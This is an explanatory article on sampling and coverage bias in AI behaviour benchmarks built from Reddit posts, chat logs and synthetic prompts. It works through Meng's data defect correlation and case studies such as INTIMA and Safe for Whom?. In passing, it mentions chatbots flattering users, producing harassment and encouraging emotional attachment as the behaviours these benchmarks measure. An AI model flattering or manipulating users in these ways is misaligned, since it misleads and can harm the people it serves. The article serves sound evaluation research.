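# Sampling bias in AI behaviour benchmarks built from online communities

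## What a benchmark's prompts are a sample of

An AI behaviour benchmark is a standard test of how a language model treats the people who use it. Its builders assemble a set of prompts, which are messages like those a user might send, and run the model on each one. A grader, who may be a person or another model, checks every response for the behaviour being studied, and the score is the percentage of responses that show it. Researchers use these tests to measure, for example, how often a model helps with dangerous requests or how prone it is to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating the user excessively.

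A sycophancy score depends on both the model and the prompts. A model that scores 12% on one set of prompts might score 3% or 40% on another, so readers can't interpret the 12% without knowing what the prompts are a sample of.

Benchmark builders get prompts from four main sources. Some take or adapt posts that people wrote in online communities for other purposes. These are harvested prompts, and they are used in INTIMA, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to people who seek companionship from them. Others use chat logs, which are records of real conversations between users and AI systems. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see companies' private logs, and it tried WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. Some builders recruit people to write prompts or hold conversations for a study, which is how the PRISM dataset was made. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation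 for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats PRISM as if it were the traffic of a deployed system. Others have a language model write synthetic prompts. OpenAI did this to generate spoken test prompts for its GPT-Live voice models from its safety policies.

### Populations, frames and who is missing

Two terms from survey statistics are useful here. The target population is everything a study is meant to support conclusions about. For a behaviour benchmark, that means user messages or conversations, such as every message people send to ChatGPT in a month, or only the conversations in which someone asks for an opinion on their own writing. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the researcher draws the sample. It might be a directory for a telephone poll, or one subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) over certain months for a harvested benchmark.

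Coverage error arises when the sampling frame omits part of the target population. This error exists before anyone draws a sample, so collecting ten times as many posts from the same subreddit does not reduce it.

In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) applied these terms to research on social media posts. They point out that the platform a researcher picks becomes the frame. Their running example is an attempt to measure approval of the US president from tweets. Even with every tweet, the researcher sees only people who chose to register on Twitter and to voice a political opinion there. This is self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to enter the sample, for reasons that may be linked to what the researcher wants to measure. One user can also write forty posts, and Sen and colleagues warn against treating each post as independent testimony from a different person.

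The standard protection against sampling bias is a probability sample, in which every unit of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. With such a sample, a pollster can interview a thousand people and put a valid margin of error on a statement about millions. Prompts harvested from online communities are not a probability sample, because nobody knows the chance that a user will post about a given chatbot conversation, and for many conversations that chance is presumably close to zero.

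Prompts drawn from chat logs can reflect actual use much more closely, but the sample still depends on which chats are eligible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew user turns uniformly at random from OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. They first excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. The sample could therefore include a conversation in which someone pasted a message into ChatGPT, but not one in which they uploaded a screenshot of it.

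### Shares and failure rates

How much a gap in the frame distorts a score depends on how differently the model behaves on the missing part. Suppose a researcher could sort all real conversations into kinds. Write *w* for the share of real use that a kind makes up, and *f* for how often the model fails on conversations of that kind (its conditional failure rate). How often the model fails across all real use, the prevalence of the failure, is then a sum over the kinds:

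true rate = Σ (*w* × *f*)

A benchmark score is a sum of the same form, but it uses the benchmark's own shares instead of the real ones, and those depend on how the builders selected the prompts.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary conversations, which make up 95% of use, and on 20% of a failure-prone kind that makes up the other 5%. Its true failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. On a benchmark with half its prompts from each kind, its measured failure rate is 10.5%, more than five times the true rate, even if every prompt is realistic and the grader makes no mistakes. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not correct this error. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error shrinks to about 0.6 of a percentage point, but the estimate stays around 10.5%.

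The wrong shares can also change which of two models looks better. Model A below is the one just described, and model B is slightly worse on ordinary conversations but much better on failure-prone ones.

| | Fails on ordinary conversations | Fails on failure-prone conversations | True rate (95/5 split) | Benchmark score (50/50 split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 10.5% |
| Model B | 2% | 10% | 2.4% | 6% |

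Model B comes out ahead on the benchmark but behind in use. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes the same reversal in tests of ability, where a benchmark and its target support different conclusions about the same two models because they weight easy and hard questions differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how large the distortion can get. OpenAI tested the model on difficult prompts from real traffic, a set built around cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment on 17.8% of the prompts in that category. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated the figure at 0.056% of turns. The company calls the second estimate experimental and says its biases are sometimes significant, but they would have to be enormous to explain a three-hundredfold gap. OpenAI also warns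 that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

Several groups have proposed weighting benchmark results by how common each kind of prompt is in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse each category of harmful request by how common that category is in WildChat. Before this weighting, refusal rates looked broadly similar across categories, which the paper attributes to benchmark design. Builders of ability tests often give every subject equal weight, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends estimating the weights from usage logs instead.

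Equal weighting is a choice about how much each part of a benchmark counts, just as unequal weighting is. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) pools many smaller benchmarks and counts each conversation equally in its main estimates, so components with more conversations have more influence on the total. It also recomputes the results with each component weighted equally, and with each component left out in turn. These are sensible checks on how far the total depends on the mix, but they cannot show whether any of the mixes resembles what users do.

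So far the failure rates themselves have stayed put. They need not. A person describing a quarrel to strangers on a forum supplies background and pleads a case, and the same person might type one line to a chatbot. If the model reacts to the difference, the benchmark has changed *f* as well as *w*. Suppose forum-style wording pushes the 20% failure rate up to 30%. Then even a benchmark with exactly the right 95/5 split gives 2.45% instead of 1.95%, and no adjustment of the shares addresses the cause. With *b* for a kind's share of the benchmark and *g* for the failure rate on the benchmark's version of those prompts, the whole error splits into two sums:

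score − true rate = Σ (*b* − *w*) × *f* + Σ *b* × (*g* − *f*)

The first sum comes from wrong shares and the second from altered failure rates, so the two can cancel. If the wording of a half-and-half benchmark happened to lower the 20% failure rate to 2.9%, the benchmark would produce the correct score of 1.95% by accident.

The line between the two sums depends on how finely the researcher sorts the prompts. If "relationship advice" is a single kind and a benchmark contains only its most desperate examples, the model's failure rate on relationship advice seems to have changed, and the researcher can't see that the mix of cases is responsible. If the researcher splits the kind into mild and desperate cases, the same discrepancy becomes a difference in their shares, which could be corrected with good data on how common each is.

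### How builders choose their prompts

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the best available survey of current practice. It reviews construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The review started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, going back to 2018 for three of them and 2020 for the others. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire that included how the benchmark's builders had selected their test items.

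By their count, 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, meaning their builders took whatever dataset was easy to get. Only 17.1% used any random or stratified sampling (stratified sampling draws separately within chosen groups). Synthetic examples were used to increase the size of 47.5% of the benchmarks.

These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Elsewhere in the same paper, 12.3% of benchmarks rely exclusively on convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" use it in part, which would make 39.3% in all. The reviewers also often disagreed about sampling method. When two of them independently coded each of 46 papers, their answers overlapped by only 37.8% on average, the second-lowest agreement of the 30 items checked. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.122 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random selection is probably still the exception, since it would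 have to be far more common than the reviewers thought for that to change. But the review mainly covered ability tests. Alignment, the category closest to behaviour benchmarks, accounted for 8.1% of the total.

The 17.1% figure is a poor guide to how many benchmarks sample real use. Bean and colleagues counted sampling as random if the builders defined a space of possible tasks and drew from it at random. A random draw of posts from one subreddit would count, because it is a probability sample of that subreddit, but it would still have all of the subreddit's coverage error.

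*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) directly compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks made up of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public chat log. The benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries, depending on the measure of similarity. This is a serious problem if the benchmarks are meant to represent ordinary use, but it may not be one if they are meant to represent deliberate attacks, since attackers' messages could well look like AdvBench. The paper acknowledges this and reports no known large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

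### Total survey error and total evaluation error

Total survey error is survey researchers' list of the ways an estimate can differ from the truth. Groves and Lyberg (2010) write in *Total survey error* that it grew out of attention to the gap between the conditions under which probability samples give unbiased estimates and the conditions under which people actually run surveys. They also note that most surveys never estimate the separate components, because doing so takes so much work.

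The inventory divides errors into two kinds, measurement and representation. Measurement errors separate the recorded answer from the true one, as when a respondent forgets something or shades the truth. Altered failure rates in a benchmark are errors of this kind. Representation errors, which include coverage error, nonresponse and faulty reweighting, separate the people who answered from the target population. A benchmark with the wrong shares has this problem. Sen and colleagues show that the choice of platform can cause both kinds of error. It determines who is present, and the platform's design and customs shape what those people write. Twitter's character limit makes opinions terse, and a site that offers only a "like" button discourages unpopular ones. A benchmark builder who chooses a subreddit therefore takes on both problems.

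Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts the inventory for AI testing under the name "total evaluation error". His statistical model divides the variation in scores among the test items, the wording of instructions, the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the choice of model, including the models used as judges, and repeated runs. In one demonstration on 141 prompt-response pairs from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Across his safety and ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, which matters when comparing two models with close scores.

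In the safety demonstration, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%, but the wording that varied was in the judge's instructions. Each item paired a fixed user prompt with a fixed response, and Messing requires such variants to leave the benchmark content unchanged. The figure therefore does not show whether a model would have answered differently if the user had phrased the message another way.

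The framework also doesn't cover who supplied the prompts. It treats a benchmark's items as a random sample of those that could have been drawn, so its wider, more realistic margins of error still apply only to other items from the same source. Messing writes that his method cannot show whether the prompts cover what is being tested, and he uses the established term for this gap, coverage error. His example is a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which would give precise but incomplete estimates.

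Statistical guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in February 2026 has a similar limit. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which the news site ExecutiveGov describes as performance across a broader population of similar questions. For a benchmark made of forum posts, that broader population is still forum posts.

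## Self-selection: who posts in online communities

A conversation with a chatbot can become a benchmark prompt only if the user is on the platform the researcher samples, finds a community there and decides to write about what happened. Moderators then have to leave the post up, and if the researcher collects popular posts, other members have to vote for it. People and conversations drop out at every step, which biases the score if the model behaves differently in the lost conversations.

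### From the public to a subreddit

In the latest Pew Research Center poll, 25% of US adults said they use Reddit, one percentage point lower than the year before (Bonnett, 2026, *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*). The poll had 5,511 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026*), so the fall could easily be noise.

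Reddit's users are better educated than Americans in general. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), about four in ten adults with a college degree used the site, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Men, adults under 30 and people who lean Democratic were also more likely to use it. The heaviest users seem to be an even narrower group. *Reddit's Power Users Could Be a Great Audience For B2B Brands* (He, 2025) describes frequent users as mainly male and millennial, and more likely than others to have high incomes and to work as managers or directors.

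Pew compares Reddit's users with American adults. For a benchmark builder, the more relevant comparison is with chatbot users, many of whom live in other countries. If chatbot users are younger and better educated than the public, the Americans among them may resemble Reddit's users fairly closely, and using Reddit would bias the benchmark less than Pew's figures suggest. A survey that asked the same people about both Reddit and chatbots could show how similar the two groups are in one country.

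The 25% figure may depend on who agrees to take surveys. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* puts the share at 45%, based on a poll of 1,509 adults in summer 2025, when Pew's figure was 26%. The margins of error are far too small to explain this gap. Pew drew home addresses at random and let people answer online, by mail or by phone. Verasight also uses random addresses, but adds panel members recruited by text message and online targeting. People who join a panel online are plausibly more likely to use Reddit, although differences in the questions or weighting could also contribute.

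Not everyone who uses a platform belongs to a community there. *Online Community and Connection in America* (McClain, Gottfried and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly four in ten US adults are part of an online community, including about half of those aged 18 to 29. This count is generous, since it includes messaging groups and online games as well as discussion forums (local news report, *Pew survey finds online communities offer connection, but many users leave*, 2026). *LGBTQ Americans Stand Out for Being Part of Online Communities* (Sidoti, 2026) reports that LGBTQ adults are also more likely to join.

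Self-selection also occurs when people leave. Gottfried (2026) reports in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community* that about a third of US adults have left an online community at some point. The most common reason was loss of interest, but 57% of those who had left cited too much arguing and 43% cited harassment. Their old posts may still be on the site, but a researcher who collects data there will find nothing about their later conversations with chatbots. This could matter for a test of sycophancy, because someone who left a forum over the arguments might well prefer to discuss the same subjects with a chatbot that rarely argues back, and the sample would not include those conversations.

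Researchers know much less about who joins communities devoted to AI companions. Most members use pseudonyms. *Technically Love*, a 2026 study of posts about human-AI romance, says this encourages people to discuss matters they might keep off sites tied to their real identity. The study also searches for relevant subreddits automatically instead of relying on one well-known community, which widens the sampling frame but still limits it to Reddit users.

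### Who writes the posts, and which ones rise

In many online communities a small minority of members write most of the posts, a pattern known as participation inequality. In 2006 the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised the rule of thumb that 90% of members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content. The proportions vary between communities.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied the subreddit r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their relationships with chatbots. The subreddit had more than 27,000 members at the time. If the rule of thumb held there, about 1% of members, or 270 people, would be writing most of the posts. The study analysed 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Even if a different member had written each one, those members would make up at most 5.6% of the membership.

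The subreddit's membership is itself small compared with the number of people who use companion products. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite more than 30 million registered users for the companion app Replika as of August 2024. Many of those accounts are presumably inactive, but if only one in a hundred belonged to someone attached to their chatbot, those people would still outnumber the subreddit's members by about eleven to one.

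The subreddit is also a poor guide to how common each product is. OpenAI's general-purpose systems accounted for 36.7% of the relationships mentioned, Character.AI for 2.6% and Replika for 1.6%. The researchers suggest that users may value ChatGPT's conversational ability, or that users of other products may gather in their own forums, such as r/replika. If they do gather separately, a benchmark built from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would mostly describe one company's customers, and one built from r/replika would describe another's.

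People also choose which of their experiences to write about, and they tend to write about events. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 19.9% of posts were pictures of users with their AI partners, 16.7% were about coping with model updates and loss, and 16.5% introduced a partner to the community. Someone who spent the evening chatting with their partner about dinner has much less reason to post. A sample of posts therefore probably over-represents turning points relative to ordinary conversations, even for the members who post most.

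Posts about a person's own relationship with a bot are also unusually emotional. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Although the search terms favoured the language of relationships and attachment, only 45% of the posts were about the user's own relationship with a bot. Of these, 67% contained language about the user's emotions, compared with 15% of posts about bots in general. The difference is useful for studying attachment, but a benchmark builder can't assume that typical messages to a companion are as emotional as posts about the relationship.

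The community's rules remove other material. Moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious, because they find it derails conversation, and they also ban politics. Posts must be at least 95% human-written outside designated threads, and members must be adults. These rules may be sensible for a support community, but a benchmark built from its posts would have few prompts in which a user asks a companion whether it is conscious. That scarcity would not show that users seldom ask.

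Votes filter the sample further. Reddit's official interface for retrieving data limited the researchers to top-ranked posts, which they describe as the community's most engaged-with content. Members vote for what they like, and in a support community they presumably like accounts of some experiences more than others.

In a study of posts from a subreddit, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 25.4% of users reported a clear net benefit from their AI relationship and 3.0% a net harm. They caution that selection bias may affect the comparison, which makes the figures hard to apply to users in general. Someone harmed by the relationship might have ended it and left the subreddit, or might have posted about the harm and received few votes. The labels are also uncertain, since a language model assigned them from the text of the posts. When the researchers repeated the classification with a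 second model, the two models agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.516 on single-answer questions.

Other communities could produce the opposite bias. On a general forum about ChatGPT, users have good reason to post shocking answers and to vote for those that others post. The same model could then look worse in prompts from that forum than in prompts from a community of enthusiasts, even if it behaves the same way towards both groups.

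### Why a larger harvest does not help

A researcher might hope to escape these problems by collecting more posts. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how much a larger sample helps. Give every conversation in the target population a 1 if it is in the sample and a 0 if it isn't. Also record the quantity of interest for each conversation, which for a failure rate is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The gap between the sample average and the population average equals the covariance of these two variables, divided by *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the first variable is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this gives

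error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The first term, *ρ*, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity measured, taken across the whole population. It is positive if failures are overrepresented and negative if they are underrepresented. The second term depends only on the fraction sampled and falls to zero when the sample includes everyone. The last term, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population. If a model fails in 1.95% of conversations, *σ* is √(0.0195 × 0.9805), or about 0.14.

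The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the researcher obtained the sample. It assumes the recorded values are correct, so for a benchmark it covers errors from wrong shares but not from altered failure rates.

Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation *ρ* extremely small. Meng compares random sampling to stirring soup, after which a spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, whatever the size of the pot. In a random sample from a population of *N*, *ρ* is typically about 1/√*N*, or 0.0001 for 100 million conversations.

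In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker simulated a larger correlation using PRISM, a dataset whose participants rated every AI response for satisfaction. They drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then averaged the ratings as if the samples were random. Compared with the true average of all the ratings, these estimates had about as much bias as a typical opt-in online survey panel.

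With 5% of the responses in the sample, the data defect correlation had an absolute value of 0.029. The second term of Meng's formula is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.36, so the error is 0.029 × 4.36, about 0.13 standard deviations. A random sample of *n* responses typically has an error of *σ*/√*n*, which is the same size when *n* is about 63. If the population contained 100,000 responses, the researcher's 5,000 ratings would be about as informative as 63 random ones.

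The bias persisted as the samples grew, while the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong number, so they contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer. For a single average with a bias of 0.126 standard deviations, a conventional 95% interval would contain the true value about 83% of the time with 63 responses, 48% with 250, and about 2% with 1,000.

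An automatic grader doesn't remove sampling bias. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts the grade for every conversation, and researchers use a smaller set of human grades to correct the predictions. Kawano and colleagues point out that if the human-graded conversations are a biased sample, the correction will be biased too.

Benchmarks built from online posts usually sample far less than 5% of conversations. Suppose a researcher collects 100,000 posts to represent 100 million conversations, and the correlation between a conversation being posted and showing the failure is 0.005. There are 999 unsampled conversations for each sampled one, so the error is 0.005 multiplied by √999 (about 31.6), or 0.158 standard deviations. A random sample of 40 conversations would typically be as accurate. If the true failure rate is 1.95%, the benchmark estimate would be about 4.1%, with a conventional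 margin of error of only about 0.1 of a percentage point.

The 0.005 in this example is the size of the correlation Meng estimated for a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. He calculated that, with a correlation of this size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Nobody has shown that the correlation for forum posts is similar, and it could be smaller or much larger.

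Collecting more posts through the same process does not reduce the error. Suppose conversations in which the model fails are twice as likely as others to end up in the sample. Collecting ten times as many posts in the same way leaves that ratio at two, so failures make up the same share of the larger sample and the error is the same. In Meng's formula, the second term falls as the sample grows, so going from 100,000 posts to a million would cut the error by about two thirds if the correlation stayed at 0.005. But the correlation rises by just enough to cancel that reduction.

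| Sample | Fraction of population | Data defect correlation | Error in standard deviations | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng's election survey | 1% | 0.005 | 0.050 | about 400 |
| PRISM simulation | 5% | 0.029 | 0.126 | about 63 |
| 100,000 posts from 100 million conversations | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.158 | about 40 |
| 1 million posts, selected in the same way | 1% | 0.016 | 0.158 | about 40 |

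The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) warns that even a small selection bias is very hard to overcome until a sample covers almost the whole population. A sample that covered 99% of a population would be accurate even if its selection was somewhat biased, but estimates don't necessarily improve steadily as a dataset grows towards that size. Harvested benchmarks, with hundreds or thousands of prompts, fall far short of that coverage.

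Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are an example of this mistake. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high in May 2021, which is about the error one would expect from a random sample of nine people. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel with only about 1,000 responses a week came much closer.

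### What could bound the correlation

This is hard to apply to a benchmark because nobody knows the correlation. Meng could estimate it for the election survey because officials had counted the votes, and Bradley and colleagues had official vaccination figures, but there is no official count of how often a chatbot flatters its users. Meng describes data quality as the most critical of the three terms and the hardest to assess. The worked cases therefore show how much error a given correlation would cause, but they can't establish that any particular benchmark is badly wrong.

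Without further assumptions, we can learn almost nothing about the population from the collected sample. Suppose a model fails on 12% of 100,000 prompts drawn from 100 million conversations. The other 99.9% of conversations could all be successes or all be failures, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.012% to 99.912%. Narrowing that range requires outside information about how the sample came about.

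It helps to think about selection ratios instead of correlations. Let *k* be how many times more likely a conversation is to enter the harvest if the model fails in it, and let *m* be the measured failure rate. If the wording of the posts has no effect of its own, then

true rate = *m* / (*m* + *k* × (1 − *m*))

A measured failure rate of 12% implies a true rate of 6.4% if failures are twice as likely as non-failures to enter the benchmark, and 21.4% if they are half as likely. A researcher who can defend those limits on the relative likelihood can report a range of 6.4% to 21.4%, which is wide but much more informative than the range without assumptions.

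Selection ratios are also easier to judge than data defect correlations. Suppose a benchmark uses 10,000 prompts to represent 100 million conversations, and it measures a failure rate of 10.5% when the true rate is 1.95%. The selection ratio is about 5.9, meaning failures were almost six times as likely as successes to enter the sample, and few people would call such a sample representative. The data defect correlation for the same sample is only about 0.006, which sounds negligible.

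Several small biases can multiply into a large one. For a chatbot conversation to appear in a collection of top posts, the user must be on the platform, join the community and post about the conversation, and the post must get past the moderators and voters. If failures were twice as likely as other conversations to get through each of these four steps, they would be sixteen times as likely to appear in the collection, and a measured failure rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of 0.8%. The steps can also offset one another. For example, users may be keen to post about a failure that the community then votes down.

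The same reasoning gives a rough test of the figures from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Reports of net benefit outnumbered reports of net harm by about 8.5 to one. If the two were equally common among all users with AI relationships, those who benefited would have to be about 8.5 times as likely to appear in the sample as those who were harmed. A factor of about 1.7 at each of the four steps would be enough to produce that ratio. The posts don't contain the facts needed to judge whether this is plausible, such as how many people leave after a bad experience.

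Some of the steps can be tested directly. Researchers who can retrieve both recent and top-ranked posts can run the model on each set, and similar failure rates would suggest that votes matter little. Moderators could share a random sample of the posts they removed. Comparing several subreddits would show how much the choice of community matters, but it would not test the choice of Reddit, since everyone in the comparison uses it.

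A researcher could test the first steps by asking a probability sample of chatbot users to share recent conversations and report whether they had ever posted about one. This would show directly how posters' conversations differ from other people's, but it would be expensive. If one user in a thousand posts, a survey of 10,000 people would find about ten posters.

The most informative check is to compare the benchmark with a random sample of chat logs from the population it is supposed to represent. A researcher could run the same model on prompts from both, grade the responses in the same way and measure the gap. Dividing this gap by the other two terms of Meng's formula gives the correlation, provided the wording of the posts has not also changed how the model responds. For many benchmarks, only the company that holds the logs could run this check, and the users in public logs are also self-selected.

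An estimate from such a check would not necessarily apply to other measurements. Meng stresses that data quality depends on the purpose, so the same dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another. For example, a subreddit might give a nearly accurate rate of factual errors but a very inaccurate rate of sycophancy. A new model may also fail in different conversations from the old one, which would change the correlation even if the prompts stayed the same. The estimate would be most useful to a builder who returns to the same community, selects posts in the same way and tests for the same behaviour.

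## Keyword searches and hand selection: how posts become test prompts

Benchmark builders have to find relevant posts among millions, decide which to use and turn them into prompts a person might type to a chatbot. Papers usually describe this work in a paragraph or two, although it can change the mix of people and behaviours in the benchmark as much as self-selection does.

### From 698 posts to 368 prompts

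INTIMA tests whether chatbots encourage or restrain emotional attachment. To build it, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) searched an archive of posts from r/ChatGPT, a general forum about the chatbot, for the word "companion". The search covered June 2023 to December 2024 and returned 698 posts. They selected 53 that gave detailed personal accounts of companionship.

The choice of forum leaves out people who use a dedicated companion app and discuss it elsewhere, but the keyword probably excludes more people. Someone who calls a chatbot their boyfriend, their therapist or "Nova" may never write "companion". Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people often form relationships with chatbots unintentionally, while using them for something practical. Such a person might write that they started out asking for help with essays and now talk to the chatbot every night. INTIMA includes this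 progression among its behaviours, so the search found some of these people, but only those who also used the keyword.

Choosing posts by hand then favours people who write at length about their feelings. A user who chats with ChatGPT for company twice a week but mentions it in one sentence of a post about something else is unlikely to be among the 53.

Kaffee and colleagues read the chosen posts and labelled the behaviours that recurred in them, such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people or turning to it in grief. Two annotators labelled 50 posts separately to check for consistency. The result was a list of 32 behaviour labels in four groups.

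The researchers had language models write the test prompts rather than using the posts themselves. For each code, they wrote a one-sentence instruction, such as a request for four prompts in which the user loses track of time in conversation with the assistant. They gave the instructions to three models from different developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5-72B), and each model wrote four prompts per code. Llama's prompts were the weakest. The researchers trimmed some of them and threw out all four for "mirror", the code for a chatbot that copies the user's manner. The paper lists 32 codes but gives no instruction for one of them, "engaging interaction". That leaves 31 × 4 × 3 − 4 = 368 prompts.

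INTIMA thus takes its list of behaviours from Reddit and its wording from language models. The instructions also narrowed some of the behaviours. In the codebook, "mirror" covers any mention of the chatbot reflecting the user, but the instruction was limited to prompts in which the mirroring creates "emotional closeness". This excludes a user who noticed the mirroring and found it creepy.

Every code has twelve prompts except "mirror", which has eight. Receiving a virtual present from the chatbot therefore counts as much as being lonely, however often each occurs in real conversations. The procedure also discards how often each behaviour appeared in the posts. This sometimes made little difference to the balance between groups of codes. The annotators applied codes for the assistant's traits 39 times and codes for the user's vulnerabilities 23 times, a ratio of 1.7 to one, and the benchmark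 has 140 and 84 prompts for these groups, almost the same ratio. However, the benchmark doesn't preserve the frequencies within each group. The frequencies in the posts would have been poor estimates of real use anyway, since they came from 53 posts that the researchers had chosen for their detail.

Kaffee and colleagues wanted prompts that would bring out companionship behaviour in many contexts and emotional registers, so that they could compare how models respond rather than estimate frequencies. They now publish these comparisons on the *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*. Equal numbers suit that aim because a random sample of ChatGPT messages the size of INTIMA might contain no virtual presents, and responses to them could then not be measured.

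For a benchmark with this aim, a complete list of behaviours is important, but a small set of posts can easily miss some. If 53 posts were a random draw, a behaviour found in 5% of such posts would have about a 7% chance of appearing in none of them, and one found in 2% would have a 34% chance. Hand selection could make such omissions more or less likely, depending on whether the researchers looked for variety.

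INTIMA seems to be missing at least one behaviour. About a sixth of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI concerned model updates and loss. INTIMA has a code for users who turn to the chatbot while grieving, but none for users who grieve because an update has changed the chatbot. This may be because INTIMA's posts end in the month when the other collection begins. A new search could fill the gap, but more prompts for the existing codes could not.

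Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite's *INTIMA* (2026), the version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, still has 31 behaviours and 368 prompts. The main change is that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT5-mini replace o3-mini among the models tested. The 2025 paper has no limitations section, and the conference slides by Kaffee and colleagues cover the grading labels and results but not how the posts were sampled. Both versions report that responses encouraging companionship were much more common than responses setting boundaries. Most of the 368 prompts come from instructions that asked for emotional warmth, so this result could easily change with a different mix.

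### Forty-eight questions from 2,700 posts

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used more search terms and more automation. They studied whether advice on health and money that seems safe in general is also safe for a particular vulnerable person. They chose four themes in each area, then searched three subreddits per theme for five phrases. For debt, they searched r/personalfinance, r/Debt and r/povertyfinance for phrases such as "drowning in debt". The searches produced 1,452 health posts and 1,248 finance posts.

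Language models did most of the remaining selection. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the posts that asked for advice, and GPT-4o mini sorted those into themes. For each theme, GPT-4o read the posts and wrote twelve questions inspired by them. Two researchers then selected six questions per theme for relevance and clarity, for a total of 48.

The search phrases favour people who already see their situation as a problem. For risky habits, the researchers searched r/stopdrinking and two other subreddits for phrases such as "drinking too much" and "cope without alcohol". Someone who drinks heavily and sees nothing wrong with it is unlikely to post there in those words. One of the final questions is close to that person's position, as it is about how to tell whether drinking is becoming a problem "if it feels normal to me". But the people least likely to ask that question are probably also the hardest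 to find by keyword.

GPT-4o filtered the questions further, under instructions to keep only high-stakes ones in everyday language, with no personal details or terms like "Roth IRA" (an American retirement account). The safest answer also had to depend heavily on the asker's circumstances, such as their income, debts or age.

In the study's main result, an automatic grader, OpenAI's o3 model, rated the chatbots' answers at about 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the user, and rated the same answers at about 3 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. This two-point drop applies to questions that the researchers had selected for being sensitive to circumstances. The drop would presumably be smaller for a question such as what an index fund is. The researchers also told the grader that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggested,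 which could account for up to half of the drop.

The effect went in the same direction with all three chatbots in both subject areas, so its direction is more certain than its size. Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory, advise caution about the exact numbers and say their scenarios can't represent every context in which advice could do harm.

In a second experiment, they put personal details back by adding one, three or five facts about the user, such as income and debts, before each question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which were most relevant to safe advice and, separately, by asking 100 regular chatbot users per theme which they would be most likely to mention. The two rankings were very similar. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. Removing the details had therefore made the chatbots score up to one point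 lower for these users than they would if people disclosed that much. Nobody knows whether people do disclose that much, because the rankings only record what they said they would share.

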